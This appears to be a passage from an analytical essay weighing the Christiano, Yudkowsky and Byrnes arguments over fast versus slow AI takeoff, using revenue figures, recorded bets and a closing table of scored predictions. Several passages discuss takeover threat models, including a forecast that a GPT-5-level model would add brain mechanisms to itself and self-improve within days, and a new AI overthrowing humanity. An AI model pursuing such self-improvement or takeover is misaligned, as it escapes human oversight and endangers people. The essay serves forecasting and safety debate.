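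Revenue may also understate impact, which is what Christiano wanted to measure. In February 2026 a programmer who interviewed Byrnes said he paid $200 a month for a coding agent and would pay $20,000, roughly what he would pay an engineer. He is an enthusiast, and most customers surely get less than a hundred times what they pay in value. But if AI were worth even ten times its price on average, the ratio would be nearly 7 with the lower ceiling.

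On Christiano's assumptions, AI revenue since ChatGPT has made his 2023 argument roughly twice as strong. He expected the ratio to rise from 3/2 to 3 as AI grew, and it has. His argument depends only on AI having earned the money before any takeoff, not on how much of the growth ChatGPT caused.

### Tritium and the translation industry

Byrnes did not dispute the arithmetic, but he objected that it used a forecast he had not made. He thinks language models are not an early form of the AI he has in mind, and that no early form of it exists yet. His own forecast about takeoff was that less than two years would pass between the time when people widely understand how AGI could work and the time when it transforms everything. That forecast does not cover how much money other software makes in the meantime.

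Byrnes compared his belief in an abrupt takeoff to the law of conservation of energy, which does not determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be wrong to treat the law as implicitly predicting a half-life spread evenly between a tiny fraction of a second and the age of the universe, and then count the real value of about 12 years against it. A physicist who believes in the law works out the half-life from other knowledge, and he would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the products can do and how big their markets are.

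Byrnes also thought a billion-dollar AI industry had always been easy to predict. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using Babel Fish, a poor machine translator, in the 1990s. He argued that nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI short of AGI would stay below $1 billion a year forever. In his view, Christiano's position implied an obvious prediction, that AI would earn more than $1 billion before takeoff, and a controversial one, that it would earn something like $100 trillion, and confirming the obvious one should not change anyone's mind. Byrnes admitted that he was guessing what people had found obvious in the past without checking what they wrote.

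There is a little evidence that a billion dollars in a single year from large language models and their relatives was less certain than Byrnes suggested. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an online essay written when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's main language model, cites a median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that the GPT models would bring in $1 billion from customers over four to five years. That is about $200–250 million a year for one company's models, so forecasters took AI revenue seriously, but a median forecast also means they saw about an even chance of less.

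Christiano answered that people had not found it obvious that a model trained to imitate human text would hold customer support conversations, write marketing copy, or write code good enough to help software engineers. It was not obvious in 2023 whether such models would manage serious debugging or draw diagrams for research papers. Byrnes accepted that anyone who hadn't expected language models to do so much, or to improve so quickly, had to change their mind, himself included. Having done so, he thought he learned nothing more from the revenue figure. The IT industry was worth over $1 trillion a year, he said, and companies spent more than $1 billion on support contracts for Linux, so he was mostly surprised that the figure was so low.

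Byrnes's objection can be expressed in Christiano's formula by raising the floor. Suppose everybody always knew that AI would earn at least $1 billion a year. The range then has four tenfold steps up to $10 trillion, and the ratio at $1 billion is exactly 1, which means no evidence. At $135 billion the ratio is 2.1, or 1.7 with the $100 trillion ceiling. The objection was therefore strong in 2023 but gets weaker every year. The two companies' combined run rate is now more than twice the size of the translation industry Byrnes mentioned, and more than a tenth of his figure for IT.

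### Where the plateau would have to be

A stronger answer than the arithmetic was Christiano's point that if AI systems short of AGI transform the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow, whatever AGI does later. Someone can hold any theory of AGI without predicting anything about ordinary AI products. But anyone who claims that takeoff will be abrupt is also claiming that lesser systems won't transform the world first, and that claim can turn out to be false.

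This seems right, and it limits how far the tritium comparison applies. Byrnes's theory of what AGI is doesn't predict chatbot revenue, but his takeoff forecast does rule something out. He conceded this, saying he expected that AI would not match the agricultural or industrial revolution unless it became importantly different from current language models. He thought there had been very little evidence about that so far.

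Byrnes suggested that language models might have as much effect as the internet, the car or the printing press, and no more. That would be enormous by everyday standards. But in his opinion, a slow takeoff is useful to people who worry about AI because it produces smaller failures that resemble the later dangerous ones, or changes the world so much that plans made today no longer make sense, and language models in this scenario would do neither. He thought people working on AGI risk in a world without the internet would be doing much the same things.

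Christiano was willing to accept this picture but wanted to know how Byrnes distributed his probability over where the plateau would be. He asked whether $10 billion a year, or $100 billion, would be no evidence at all, and whether Byrnes put everything between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If so, he asked what principle made an impact of $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. Someone can distribute their probability that way, but it only postpones the evidence. If all the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the ratio stays at 1 until AI earns $1 trillion. It rises to 1.9 by $3 trillion, and at $10 trillion the forecast is ruled out.

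Another participant explained why people with Yudkowsky's view don't think in dollars. They distinguish a weak kind of thinking, which never grows into general intelligence, from a strong kind, which does. Their theory doesn't directly predict how much revenue the weak kind will bring in, so they look for signs of the strong kind in a model's output. On this account, Yudkowsky had become less certain about how much money weak thinking could make but had seen no reason to doubt the distinction. The participant also thought the evidence was too small to complain about. Christiano had claimed a likelihood ratio of a little over four, or about two bits, and someone confident of an abrupt takeoff could accept that and remain confident.

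Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets when comparing serious views of a messy subject. Ten such factors can move somebody from 99.9% to 50%, he argued, so people cannot ignore a couple every few years. He had raised his own estimate that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world from 25% to 50%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of three. He mainly complained that he had seen only vague accounts of the division, and he wanted a description of the tasks that language models would never be able to do. Without one, he said, people could keep saying that each new achievement "is not real strong cognition" until the end.

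### Was text-davinci-003 already general?

Christiano had made the same demand a little earlier, in the comments on the winter interview in which Altman said he had expected someone else to build ChatGPT. One commenter there argued that general intelligence has a threshold. The commenter described it as the ability to work out efficiently how to solve any kind of problem, including unfamiliar ones. On this view, a system either has that ability or lacks it, much as a computer either can run any program or cannot. Systems below the threshold may become very useful, but the explosion comes when one crosses it.

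Christiano replied by asking how the commenter knew that text-davinci-003, given an open-ended goal and the ability to start copies of itself and hand them work, was not already an AGI. People are general in the sense that they can think up new ways of solving a problem, try them and keep the ones that work, and they learn most of their methods by long trial and error and by copying each other. A language model writing out its reasoning step by step might do the same. Christiano thought one could probably build an AGI in this sense out of text-davinci-003, though it would cost more to run than it was worth. If so, AI had already passed the threshold without an intelligence explosion.

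He expected AI to get better at research bit by bit instead. He was most interested in how long it would take to go from AI that speeds up research more than doubling human workers' speed would, to a civilisation that can build structures around a star to capture its energy. He thought plausible answers ranged from two months to 20 years, and guessed two to eight years.

The commenter proposed a test in which a model is told the rules of a new board game about as complex as chess and has to play as well as an average person who is also learning it. A system that could do this kind of thing and did not undergo an intelligence explosion would refute the view, provided that its developers had not deliberately trained it to ignore long-term goals. But the commenter would not have trusted any result, because nobody knows how different a game must be from the ones in the training data. Inventing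 a new scientific field unaided would be enough to prove general intelligence, but that is far more than most people can do. The commenter hoped that researchers would one day define general intelligence mathematically and look for it inside models.

That leaves the view refutable in principle but hard to refute in practice. The commenter said so openly, and did not expect to see a test of a model's behavior that would change their mind before events had settled the matter anyway. The view could still be right, but events like ChatGPT then can't support it either. If no performance by a language model could show that the threshold theory is wrong, the absence of an intelligence explosion can't show that language models are below the threshold, except by assuming the theory.

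Some people who expected an abrupt takeoff did give a date. One participant in the 2023 exchange with Byrnes thought that a model at about the level of GPT-5 might search the neuroscience literature for useful mechanisms, add them to itself, and go from there to rapid self-improvement within days. The participant had bet on GPT-5 but said it could happen sooner or later. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no such rapid self-improvement followed. This version of the abrupt view treated language models as the relevant kind of AI, so the record of those models counts against it directly.

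### Byrnes from 2023 to 2026

By the end of the 2023 exchange, Byrnes expected language models to level off at helping clever people instead of replacing them, though he added that he could be completely wrong. He distinguished knowing how to do many things from being able to figure out new things. He thought language models recombine the concepts in their training text very well, but cannot invent new concepts, notice their own contradictions and learn from both reliably enough to repeat the process indefinitely.

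He published a fuller version of this in April 2023 as *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. In a comment under it, he said he had become less sure about whether language models could overthrow humanity. He still thought other kinds of AI would be more powerful, but he had only recently considered that language models might be powerful enough anyway. He thought this would not happen, but he was not confident enough to discourage people from preparing for it.

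Two years later, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes was more specific and more extreme. He argued that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that somebody will eventually discover. As proof that it exists, he cited the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and has taken people from the African savannah to building rockets without modification. Once researchers have the new kind of AI doing anything impressive, he guessed, making it superintelligent will take zero to 30 more person-years of work and zero to two calendar years. He thought training it to human level might take about one gaming graphics card, a thousandth of the computing power that companies used for language models in 2022.

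This bears on the revenue argument because Byrnes expects the new AI to earn almost nothing before it takes over. Its developers would need little money, so investors wouldn't press them to sell it, and engineers would do better to improve the system than to turn it into a product. The small team in the basement, at the bottom of Christiano's range, is close to what Byrnes considers most likely. He also restated the forecast he had conceded to Christiano. When superintelligence comes, he wrote, language models will be better, cheaper and far more common than now, people will take them for granted, and the world will otherwise look much as it does today.

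In a long reply under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter made the gradualist case without assuming that language models will become superintelligent. The commenter applied Christiano's point that a worse version comes first to the new method, and added that people will combine that version with language models and run it on existing data centers. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have used a much larger cluster to automate a good part of AI research. The commenter also noted that language models have a simple core that can be explained in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get from that core to current models. This is a serious problem for Byrnes, because he needs the new method to go from useless to overwhelming with hardly any stage in between. He answers that something would have to hold the method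 back at the intermediate stage for years, and that he can't see what it would be, but neither side can show the other is wrong because nobody has found the algorithm.

By the February 2026 interview, coding agents had become good enough to unsettle the interviewer, who shares most of Byrnes's worries. Byrnes had not yet installed one but believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm opinion about how far language models would go, but that if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated how much they can do. He also withdrew the word "plateau", and repeated this in June 2026 in a note at the top of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better at chess and will not take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are the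 ones that matter.

This changes what Byrnes claims. Rising revenue could have refuted a plateau in general usefulness, but a permanent weakness in particular abilities is compatible with almost any revenue until AI starts transforming the world. When the interviewer asked whether language models would soon do 80% of salaried jobs, Byrnes said he would bet against it but was not very confident. He expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment. But when the interviewer suggested that unemployment above 10 or 20% would mean that the new kind of AI had arrived, he declined to commit, because many jobs may rarely require inventing new concepts.

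Byrnes did describe some things he thinks language models can't do. He does not believe that millions of them, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data from people, would invent science and build on it as humans did. He also thinks that a language model given a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practise, but no further training by trial and error, would control the robot badly. And he guessed that if he spent a year creating a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would use it less well than he could. These are much closer to the list of tasks that Christiano had asked for in 2023. The robot and the programming language would make practical tests, unlike the box. If a model passed one, Byrnes would not necessarily give up his view, since he allows that a model may solve a problem by a different route from a person, but the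 division he claims would be harder to locate.

### The premise that matters most

Almost no change to the numbers would settle the dispute. Taking OpenAI's revenue as $40 billion or $70 billion makes almost no difference, and moving the floor and ceiling of Christiano's range keeps the likelihood ratio for today's revenue between about 1.7 and 3.2. The result depends instead on whether language models belong to the same category as the AI that would take off. If they do, the rise from $1 billion to over $100 billion is moderate evidence for a gradual takeoff. If they don't, it is evidence only against the claim that lesser AI will stay unimportant, and Byrnes can set the limit high enough that the rise so far counts very little against his view.

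Christiano chose the category because most people in the debate regard large language models as the nearest thing to transformative AI, and he acknowledged that others might draw it differently. Byrnes draws it differently because of his ideas about the brain. He says openly that he does not argue for some of them in public, because he thinks the details might help someone build the kind of AI he has in mind. This is understandable, but it means that other people have to judge the central premise largely from his confidence and the examples he gives.

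ChatGPT's release did little to settle the takeoff question, because it didn't change the training method that Byrnes considers a dead end. It gave people who had thought language models were toys a good reason to move towards Christiano's view. Byrnes had already granted that language models would be useful, so he would change his mind only if they began to build up new knowledge on their own over months, or transformed the economy without doing so.

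## Which earlier predictions the episode tested

Byrnes complained that the revenue argument tested a forecast he had never made. A fairer test is whether anything about ChatGPT could have counted against each statement the two sides wrote before 30 November 2022. Most of these statements date from the autumn of 2021, when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued for weeks in a chat room and then published the logs. They spent much of that time looking for something to bet on.

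### Two people looking for a bet

"Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky" records a September 2021 discussion in which Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at Open Philanthropy, tried to help the other two find a disagreement they could measure. Christiano offered to bet on the economic value of language models after two, five and ten years, on benchmark scores, on robotics and on wages, and invited Yudkowsky to name any other quantity he liked.

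Yudkowsky accepted almost none of this. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days," he wrote. He had strong opinions about what happens once AI can improve itself, but for the next few years he would have drawn the same trend lines as Christiano or asked a superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting contests. He expected some trends to break upward but could not say which, just as he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go would be one. He wanted to bet on breaks across a whole set of trends, but he and Christiano never agreed on the odds.

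Christiano found this exasperating, because Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as AlphaGo had caught people like Christiano by surprise. If the two views give the same forecasts until the very end, neither can have the better record. Yudkowsky answered that they really disagreed about messy things that suddenly turn up one day. He would admit that he hadn't predicted them, and Christiano would say that somebody could have. That fits ChatGPT and the argument that followed it, but it would have fit almost any surprise equally well, so ChatGPT's arrival gives it little support.

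Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet over Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Christiano thought its value might climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on anything except Christiano's curve. They never settled the terms, but Yudkowsky would probably have won. Four doublings from $10 million make $160 million, which is what about 67,000 programmers would pay in a year for a coding agent at $200 a month. Christiano was right that AI would first produce poor coding assistants and then steadily better ones, but his estimate of their value was almost certainly far too low.

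Each also listed evidence that would move him towards the other's view. Yudkowsky said that once spending on a particular project to build AGI passed $50 billion, an outsider should begin, weakly, to favor Christiano's view. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI stayed a small industry, if it looked very clever without adding much value, or if a design change improved results as much as making a model ten times larger.

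Spending has moved closer to what Christiano expected. The $725 billion that four technology companies plan to invest in 2026 doesn't strictly meet the $50 billion test, which was for one project, but it is hard to reconcile with AI staying small. Yudkowsky, however, had said only that his view allowed AI to stay small, not that he expected it to.

### World output

Christiano formally forecast that world output would double over four years, which requires average growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubled in one year. Yudkowsky's forecast, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, was that growth stays at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (Christiano looked up the current rate and found it was nearer 3–4%.) Yudkowsky reasoned that world output adds up so many things, with so many bottlenecks, that a large improvement in one of them hardly changes the total. He expected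 AI to have little effect on it until an AI could bypass the economy altogether.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier test, whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the world ended. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky said it was consistent with his model, but that if AI had clearly caused the growth, and it was not a rebound from a pandemic, he would accept that it looked like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. The bet was flawed because Christiano could win it at any time, while Yudkowsky could win only once the world had ended.

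ChatGPT could not have contradicted either forecast. It was free when it came out, and even now OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales are about 0.1% of world output. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew a little over 3% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. At that rate, output grows about 14% in four years, compared with the 100% that Christiano's forecast requires.

Several people argued about this in 2025 in the comments on a short post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. One asked whether any evidence from the previous eight years was relevant to the old debate about takeoff. Christiano's definition concerns doublings of world output, but none had happened, and AI had had no visible effect on the total. In this sense takeoff had not started, so there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow.

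Another participant thought takeoff had started, under conditions that nobody had modelled. People used to define takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence, but it had started with programs that are not AGI. These programs can do things that most people would once have taken as proof of AGI, and they already make programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first participant replied that this didn't make the gradual view correct. In his 2018 essay, Christiano had expected AI to bring economic growth of perhaps 50% a year before it brought 100%, probably with years between the two, so that the most powerful systems would arrive in a world already transformed. The world had not been transformed by 2025, so anyone who believed that takeoff had begun, or would begin within a couple of years, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

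Current growth figures support this argument, which is awkward for gradualists who also expect powerful AI soon. If world output first doubles within a single year in 2030, the takeoff counts as slow only if output has already doubled over a four-year period, 2026 to 2029 at the latest. That would require average growth of 19% a year, and growth doesn't seem to be anywhere near that. In that case, Christiano's forecast would fail even if AI's test scores rose smoothly until 2030. He had always allowed for this possibility. In the discussion that followed the 2021 exchange, he put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at about 30%, with 10–20% for the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines.

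The four-year threshold is also less natural than it looks. Christiano chose it partly because he believed that history contained no comparable acceleration. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two such accelerations around the rise of agriculture in one reconstruction of world output. In each, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the ancient figures.

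### Alarm, silence and companions

ChatGPT bears more directly on the part of Christiano's essay about people's reactions. He wrote that incredibly powerful AI would emerge when "crazy stuff is already happening (and probably everyone is already freaking out)". Yudkowsky thought this was wishful. He wrote that Covid had frightened the world too, and the world had still let regulators carry on at their usual pace and failed to build more vaccine factories. He suspected Christiano was imagining that the public would react as the two of them would.

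Yudkowsky predicted that in the years before the end, many people would look around nervously and privately wonder whether he was right, but public opinion would forbid saying so, and they would conclude that he must be mistaken. This was a remark in a chat, not a considered forecast, but it was specific enough to test, and events after ChatGPT proved it wrong, as MIRI's remarks on the Overton window confirm. As early as September 2021, Yudkowsky had noticed with surprise how far the idea was spreading.

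Christiano did better here, but the test was easy for him. ChatGPT alarmed people well before anyone had built overwhelmingly powerful AI, as he expected. He would have been wrong only if the public had stayed calm until such AI arrived, and people still had years to become alarmed. Yudkowsky's point about Covid also stands, because it was about whether frightened people do anything useful.

In 2021, the closest either man came to a prediction about chatbots was a half-joking one by Yudkowsky. Christiano had asked whether he would be surprised if, in ten years, AI was a pretty big deal but not yet AGI. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised, and listed some things they might see by then, including self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and "waifus" (cartoon girlfriends) powered by GPT-6. He thought the waifus could be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and cause a loud and arguably justified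 moral panic. He also said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as Codex or the waifus.

That second remark was shrewd. ChatGPT's jump was in users, not income, but it did come in consumer software, where companies can launch products without a permit. Yudkowsky had long argued that AI would struggle to enter housing or medicine, however capable it became. His guess about companions was worse, since people mostly used ChatGPT as a general assistant. He also placed all this in the GPT-6 era, but the excitement began with GPT-3.5.

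### What GPT-3 lacked

In September 2021 GPT-3 was more than a year old and nobody had made very much money from it. Yudkowsky thought it had few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations and is economically almost worthless. Christiano thought a much bigger reason was that GPT-3 was simply dumb.

Yudkowsky's account implies that a language model should stay nearly useless until somebody supplies a missing piece and then become valuable all at once, while Christiano's implies that its value should rise gradually as it gets less dumb. ChatGPT partly fits both. It constantly made mistakes and invented facts, yet a hundred million people used it, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a self-driving car that is 99% reliable but still nearly useless. A chatbot's mistakes usually waste a few seconds,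 whereas a car's can kill its passenger. But tuning does look like a missing piece, because it made raters like the model's answers much more while barely improving its exam scores.

They also disagreed about how language models would improve. Both thought that GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected that to change well before the end. Yudkowsky expected the change to need a big innovation in network design, not just more layers of the same kind. Christiano expected more layers to be enough, though he thought the training objective might also have to change because predicting the next word was too noisy a target.

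On the public evidence, OpenAI followed Christiano's recipe. ChatGPT ran on a newer base model from the same line as GPT-3 and was tuned with RLHF, a different training objective. OpenAI describes GPT-4 similarly, as a Transformer-style model trained on text and then tuned with RLHF, though it published few details. Whether any of these models understands what is going on is a matter of opinion, so the forecast has no clear result. But nobody has identified a new kind of network that separates GPT-3 from ChatGPT.

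Yudkowsky had warned that this would be hard to score, because hundreds of researchers try changes he can't foresee and a peculiar trick may work better than he would have guessed. Christiano tested the idea by proposing possible changes and asking him which counted as big. By Yudkowsky's answers, AI researchers were making big changes more than once a year, usually for modest gains. Christiano concluded that the size of a change mattered less than whether the resulting models stayed on the trend relating model size to performance. ChatGPT's exam scores stayed close to their trend.

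### How crowded the field was

ChatGPT bears most directly on the idea behind Christiano's whole position, that valuable and easy improvements don't go unused for long. He stated it carefully in November 2021. If many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, he would be surprised by a giant jump, and he would not expect most of the progress to come from such jumps. If solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He stressed that these are claims about what typically happens, so a single exception proves little unless his critic can say how often exceptions should occur.

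Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued over EfficientZero, a program that learned to play old Atari video games from very little practice. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view, because it seemed to be a large jump in a central line of research. Christiano replied that a fourfold improvement was unremarkable, because few people had worked on this benchmark and progress on it had been running at roughly two- to fourfold a year. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed to an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. ChatGPT raises the same difficulty, since almost nothing could refute Christiano's claim if language models in 2022 were not yet a crowded field.

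Christiano ranked several fields by how competitive they were, with Atari lowest, followed by language modelling as of 2016, image recognition as of 2014, language modelling as of 2021 and image recognition as of 2021. He said language modelling in 2021 was "not even very competitive" compared with the semiconductor industry, which was three or four orders of magnitude larger. Anything close to transformative AI would be far more competitive than any field in the ranking. His claim therefore allowed for jumps in language models in 2022, and he had said so in advance.

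He had also said that his view would be seriously challenged by a big AI application that somebody achieved through a clever insight in an uncrowded domain. ChatGPT was a big application, and very few teams were tuning language models with RLHF. The rest of the description fits less well, because OpenAI was already a leader in language models. The insight was also public, and Anthropic had already acted on it. Yudkowsky had summarised Christiano's view as ruling out anyone spending $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. OpenAI had no such lead over Google and DeepMind.

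A year before ChatGPT, a critic in the discussion after the 2021 exchange pointed out that any verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. When a startup beats large companies, a defender of Christiano can always say that the startup's particular problem was uncrowded, even though software as a whole was crowded. Similarly, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight at the time of the Wright brothers, but quite a lot were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. Another participant replied that the model is supposed to work this way, because progress looks jumpier in a narrow field than in a broad one, where the jumps average out.

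ChatGPT gives the same result:

| Where one draws the field | Who was in it in 2022 | The step that came with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All of AI | Thousands of companies and laboratories | No measurable break |
| Large language models | Several well-funded companies | Zero to eight months of progress in exam scores |
| Language models tuned with RLHF | A few teams, OpenAI and Anthropic among them | Better conversation, though most of the gain in following instructions came earlier |
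| A strong language model on a free public chat page | Almost nobody | A record rise in users |

The jump is bigger in emptier fields, as Christiano's model implies. But the field in the last row is the one that changed public opinion, and few people would have thought of it as a field before OpenAI entered it. The critic had expected this problem. He argued that innovations vary so widely in importance that one small field can outweigh all the others, as the Manhattan Project did among military technologies, and that averaging over fields won't smooth this out. Christiano replied that he would be surprised to see an obscure technology suddenly overtake the best existing one at something people care about a great deal. He said this happens but accounts for a minority of progress.

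Christiano also thought that people usually see a new approach coming. It starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, and in an important area investors notice well before it overtakes the old one. When a technology seems to appear suddenly, it is usually because a private project put in perhaps 20 person-years of work before announcing it, so insiders saw gradual improvement while outsiders saw a jump. In 2021 he believed that even these apparent jumps were becoming rare. The ChatGPT episode counts against that belief, because OpenAI had a trained GPT-4 for about seven months while outsiders were judging AI by weaker models. Yudkowsky had predicted that, when AGI came, prototypes would be much more advanced than anything companies were selling, and GPT-4 was a mild early example of that gap.

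### Ability that nobody had reached

Yudkowsky made his best forecast about unused ideas in a November 2021 discussion of machine translation. He said GPT-3 seemed to understand what it read well enough that the same knowledge should produce really good translation, if someone knew how to get at it. He called this typical of his way of thinking and added that people can fail to notice such a thing for an arbitrarily long time.

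That describes a capability overhang in the relevant model, a year before ChatGPT. Christiano asked why, if people can overlook a valuable ability indefinitely, this should be likely for transformative AI but unlikely for translation. Yudkowsky never gave him odds for translation, and ChatGPT's release doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI had noticed the unused ability and was working on it.

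Christiano's forecast from the same discussion has also held up reasonably well. Asked what boring progress in translation would look like, he described a company, probably Google, training a big language model, tuning it on a smaller set of high-quality examples and doing a fair amount of ordinary engineering. OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way, so he already knew the general method. However, he expected it to produce a better translator and gave no sign of expecting a product that a hundred million people would try within two months.

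Christiano's earlier view of RLHF would be the sharpest test, but no one knows for certain what it was. Habryka, who was unsure of the details, recalled that Christiano had doubted RLHF's commercial value by applying the crowded-field idea to it. If so, the inference failed if RLHF was what made ChatGPT succeed, since hardly any other company had bothered with it, but held up if Christiano was right in 2023 that training on example dialogues would have done nearly as well. The disputed recollection therefore can't settle the question alone, because its significance depends on the value of RLHF, which is also disputed.

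Chip companies provided a clearer test of the same idea. In September 2021 Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky remarked that this seemed odd if the world worked as Christiano thinks. Christiano answered that the potential profits had been too small to attract serious rivals, that Google was catching up quickly, and that the markup would shrink over the coming years. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and accepted TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet the year before, because Nvidia had risen 70% and his semiconductor shares 50%.

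Christiano was wrong again, by a much wider margin. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's market value had grown far more than TSMC's, and its quarterly revenue in mid-2026 was about double that of a year earlier. ChatGPT helped to cause the demand, so it is understandable that Christiano missed its size. But he had argued that large profits attract competitors who then compete them away. The profits became enormous, and years later Nvidia still collects most of them. Chips are hard to design and harder to manufacture in quantity, which may explain the delay. The delay also suggests that "for long" can mean many years, even when everybody knows how profitable the market is.

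### How fast AI moves through the human range

ChatGPT helped to test another forecast Christiano made in 2021, but only by providing a starting point from which to measure progress. He told Yudkowsky that the abrupt view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, while he expected it to take years, though not decades, to move through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky's closest forecast was that the time between an AI first becoming competent at a narrow skill and surpassing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go.

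In the 2025 discussion under Shlegeris's post, one participant read an earlier remark by Yudkowsky as an admission that he had been wrong about this, then apologised for reading it sloppily. Yudkowsky replied that no apology was needed. He wrote that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. Another reader asked why anyone should describe current programs as village idiots if they don't get their abilities in the way people do, and Byrnes would presumably ask the same. Still, Yudkowsky's concession is the clearest case in this dispute of somebody giving up a prediction.

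The one forecast on which both men put numbers went the other way. In the September conversation, Christiano had offered to bet on how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Later that autumn they settled on a simpler question, whether an AI could win a gold medal by the 2025 contest. Christiano put the probability at 8% at most, and Yudkowsky at 16% at least.

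In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limits, enough for gold. The result was at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. That is somewhat more than the 3/2 Christiano claimed in 2023 on the basis of AI revenue, and less than the 3 or so he could claim now. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so neither deserves much credit for predicting it.

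The result is stronger evidence about the speed of progress than about whether it comes in jumps. DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard in 2024, one point short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems. A slightly worse system therefore came before the better one, which fits Christiano's general argument. But he had failed to predict how soon the systems would come. In 2021 he had claimed that he would beat Yudkowsky on practically any category of prediction they could specify, and he lost on the one they did specify.

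By contrast, neither man had written down a probability that a chatbot would reach a hundred million users by early 2023. Nobody can therefore calculate the ratio of their probabilities for ChatGPT, and each side could explain it afterwards. The table below lists the main statements and how they turned out.

| Statement from before ChatGPT | What would have counted against it | What happened | Verdict |
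|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | Growth stayed a little over 3% a year | Untested |
| Yudkowsky: growth stays ordinary until the end | Growth of about 10% in a year, caused by AI | The same | Not contradicted, but ChatGPT could not have contradicted it |
| Christiano: very powerful AI comes years before overwhelming AI, in an alarmed world | Overwhelming AI arriving in a calm world | Alarm spread soon after ChatGPT | Right about alarm so far; the rest is untested |
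| Yudkowsky: people will worry in private and keep quiet in public | Open public discussion of AI catastrophe | MIRI reported much more of it | Wrong |
| Christiano: big jumps are rare in crowded, valuable fields | A large jump in a crowded field | A small step in exam scores and a huge one in users | Holds for language models as a whole; of little use for predicting ChatGPT |
| Christiano: competitors will erode Nvidia's lead | Nvidia outperforming other AI companies for years | It did | Wrong |
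| Yudkowsky: people can overlook ability inside GPT-3 indefinitely | Companies using the ability promptly | OpenAI saw it early; the public saw it late | Partly right |
| Christiano: more scale and perhaps a new training objective will be enough for models to understand what is going on | Progress stalling for want of a new kind of network | ChatGPT and GPT-4 followed his recipe | Supported, though "understand" is vague |
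| Yudkowsky: AI passes quickly from village idiot to Einstein | A passage lasting years | Years, by his own account | Wrong, as he has said |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: Christiano at most 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | For Christiano, a gold medal; for Yudkowsky, none | Gold-standard results in July 2025 | Favors Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 2 |
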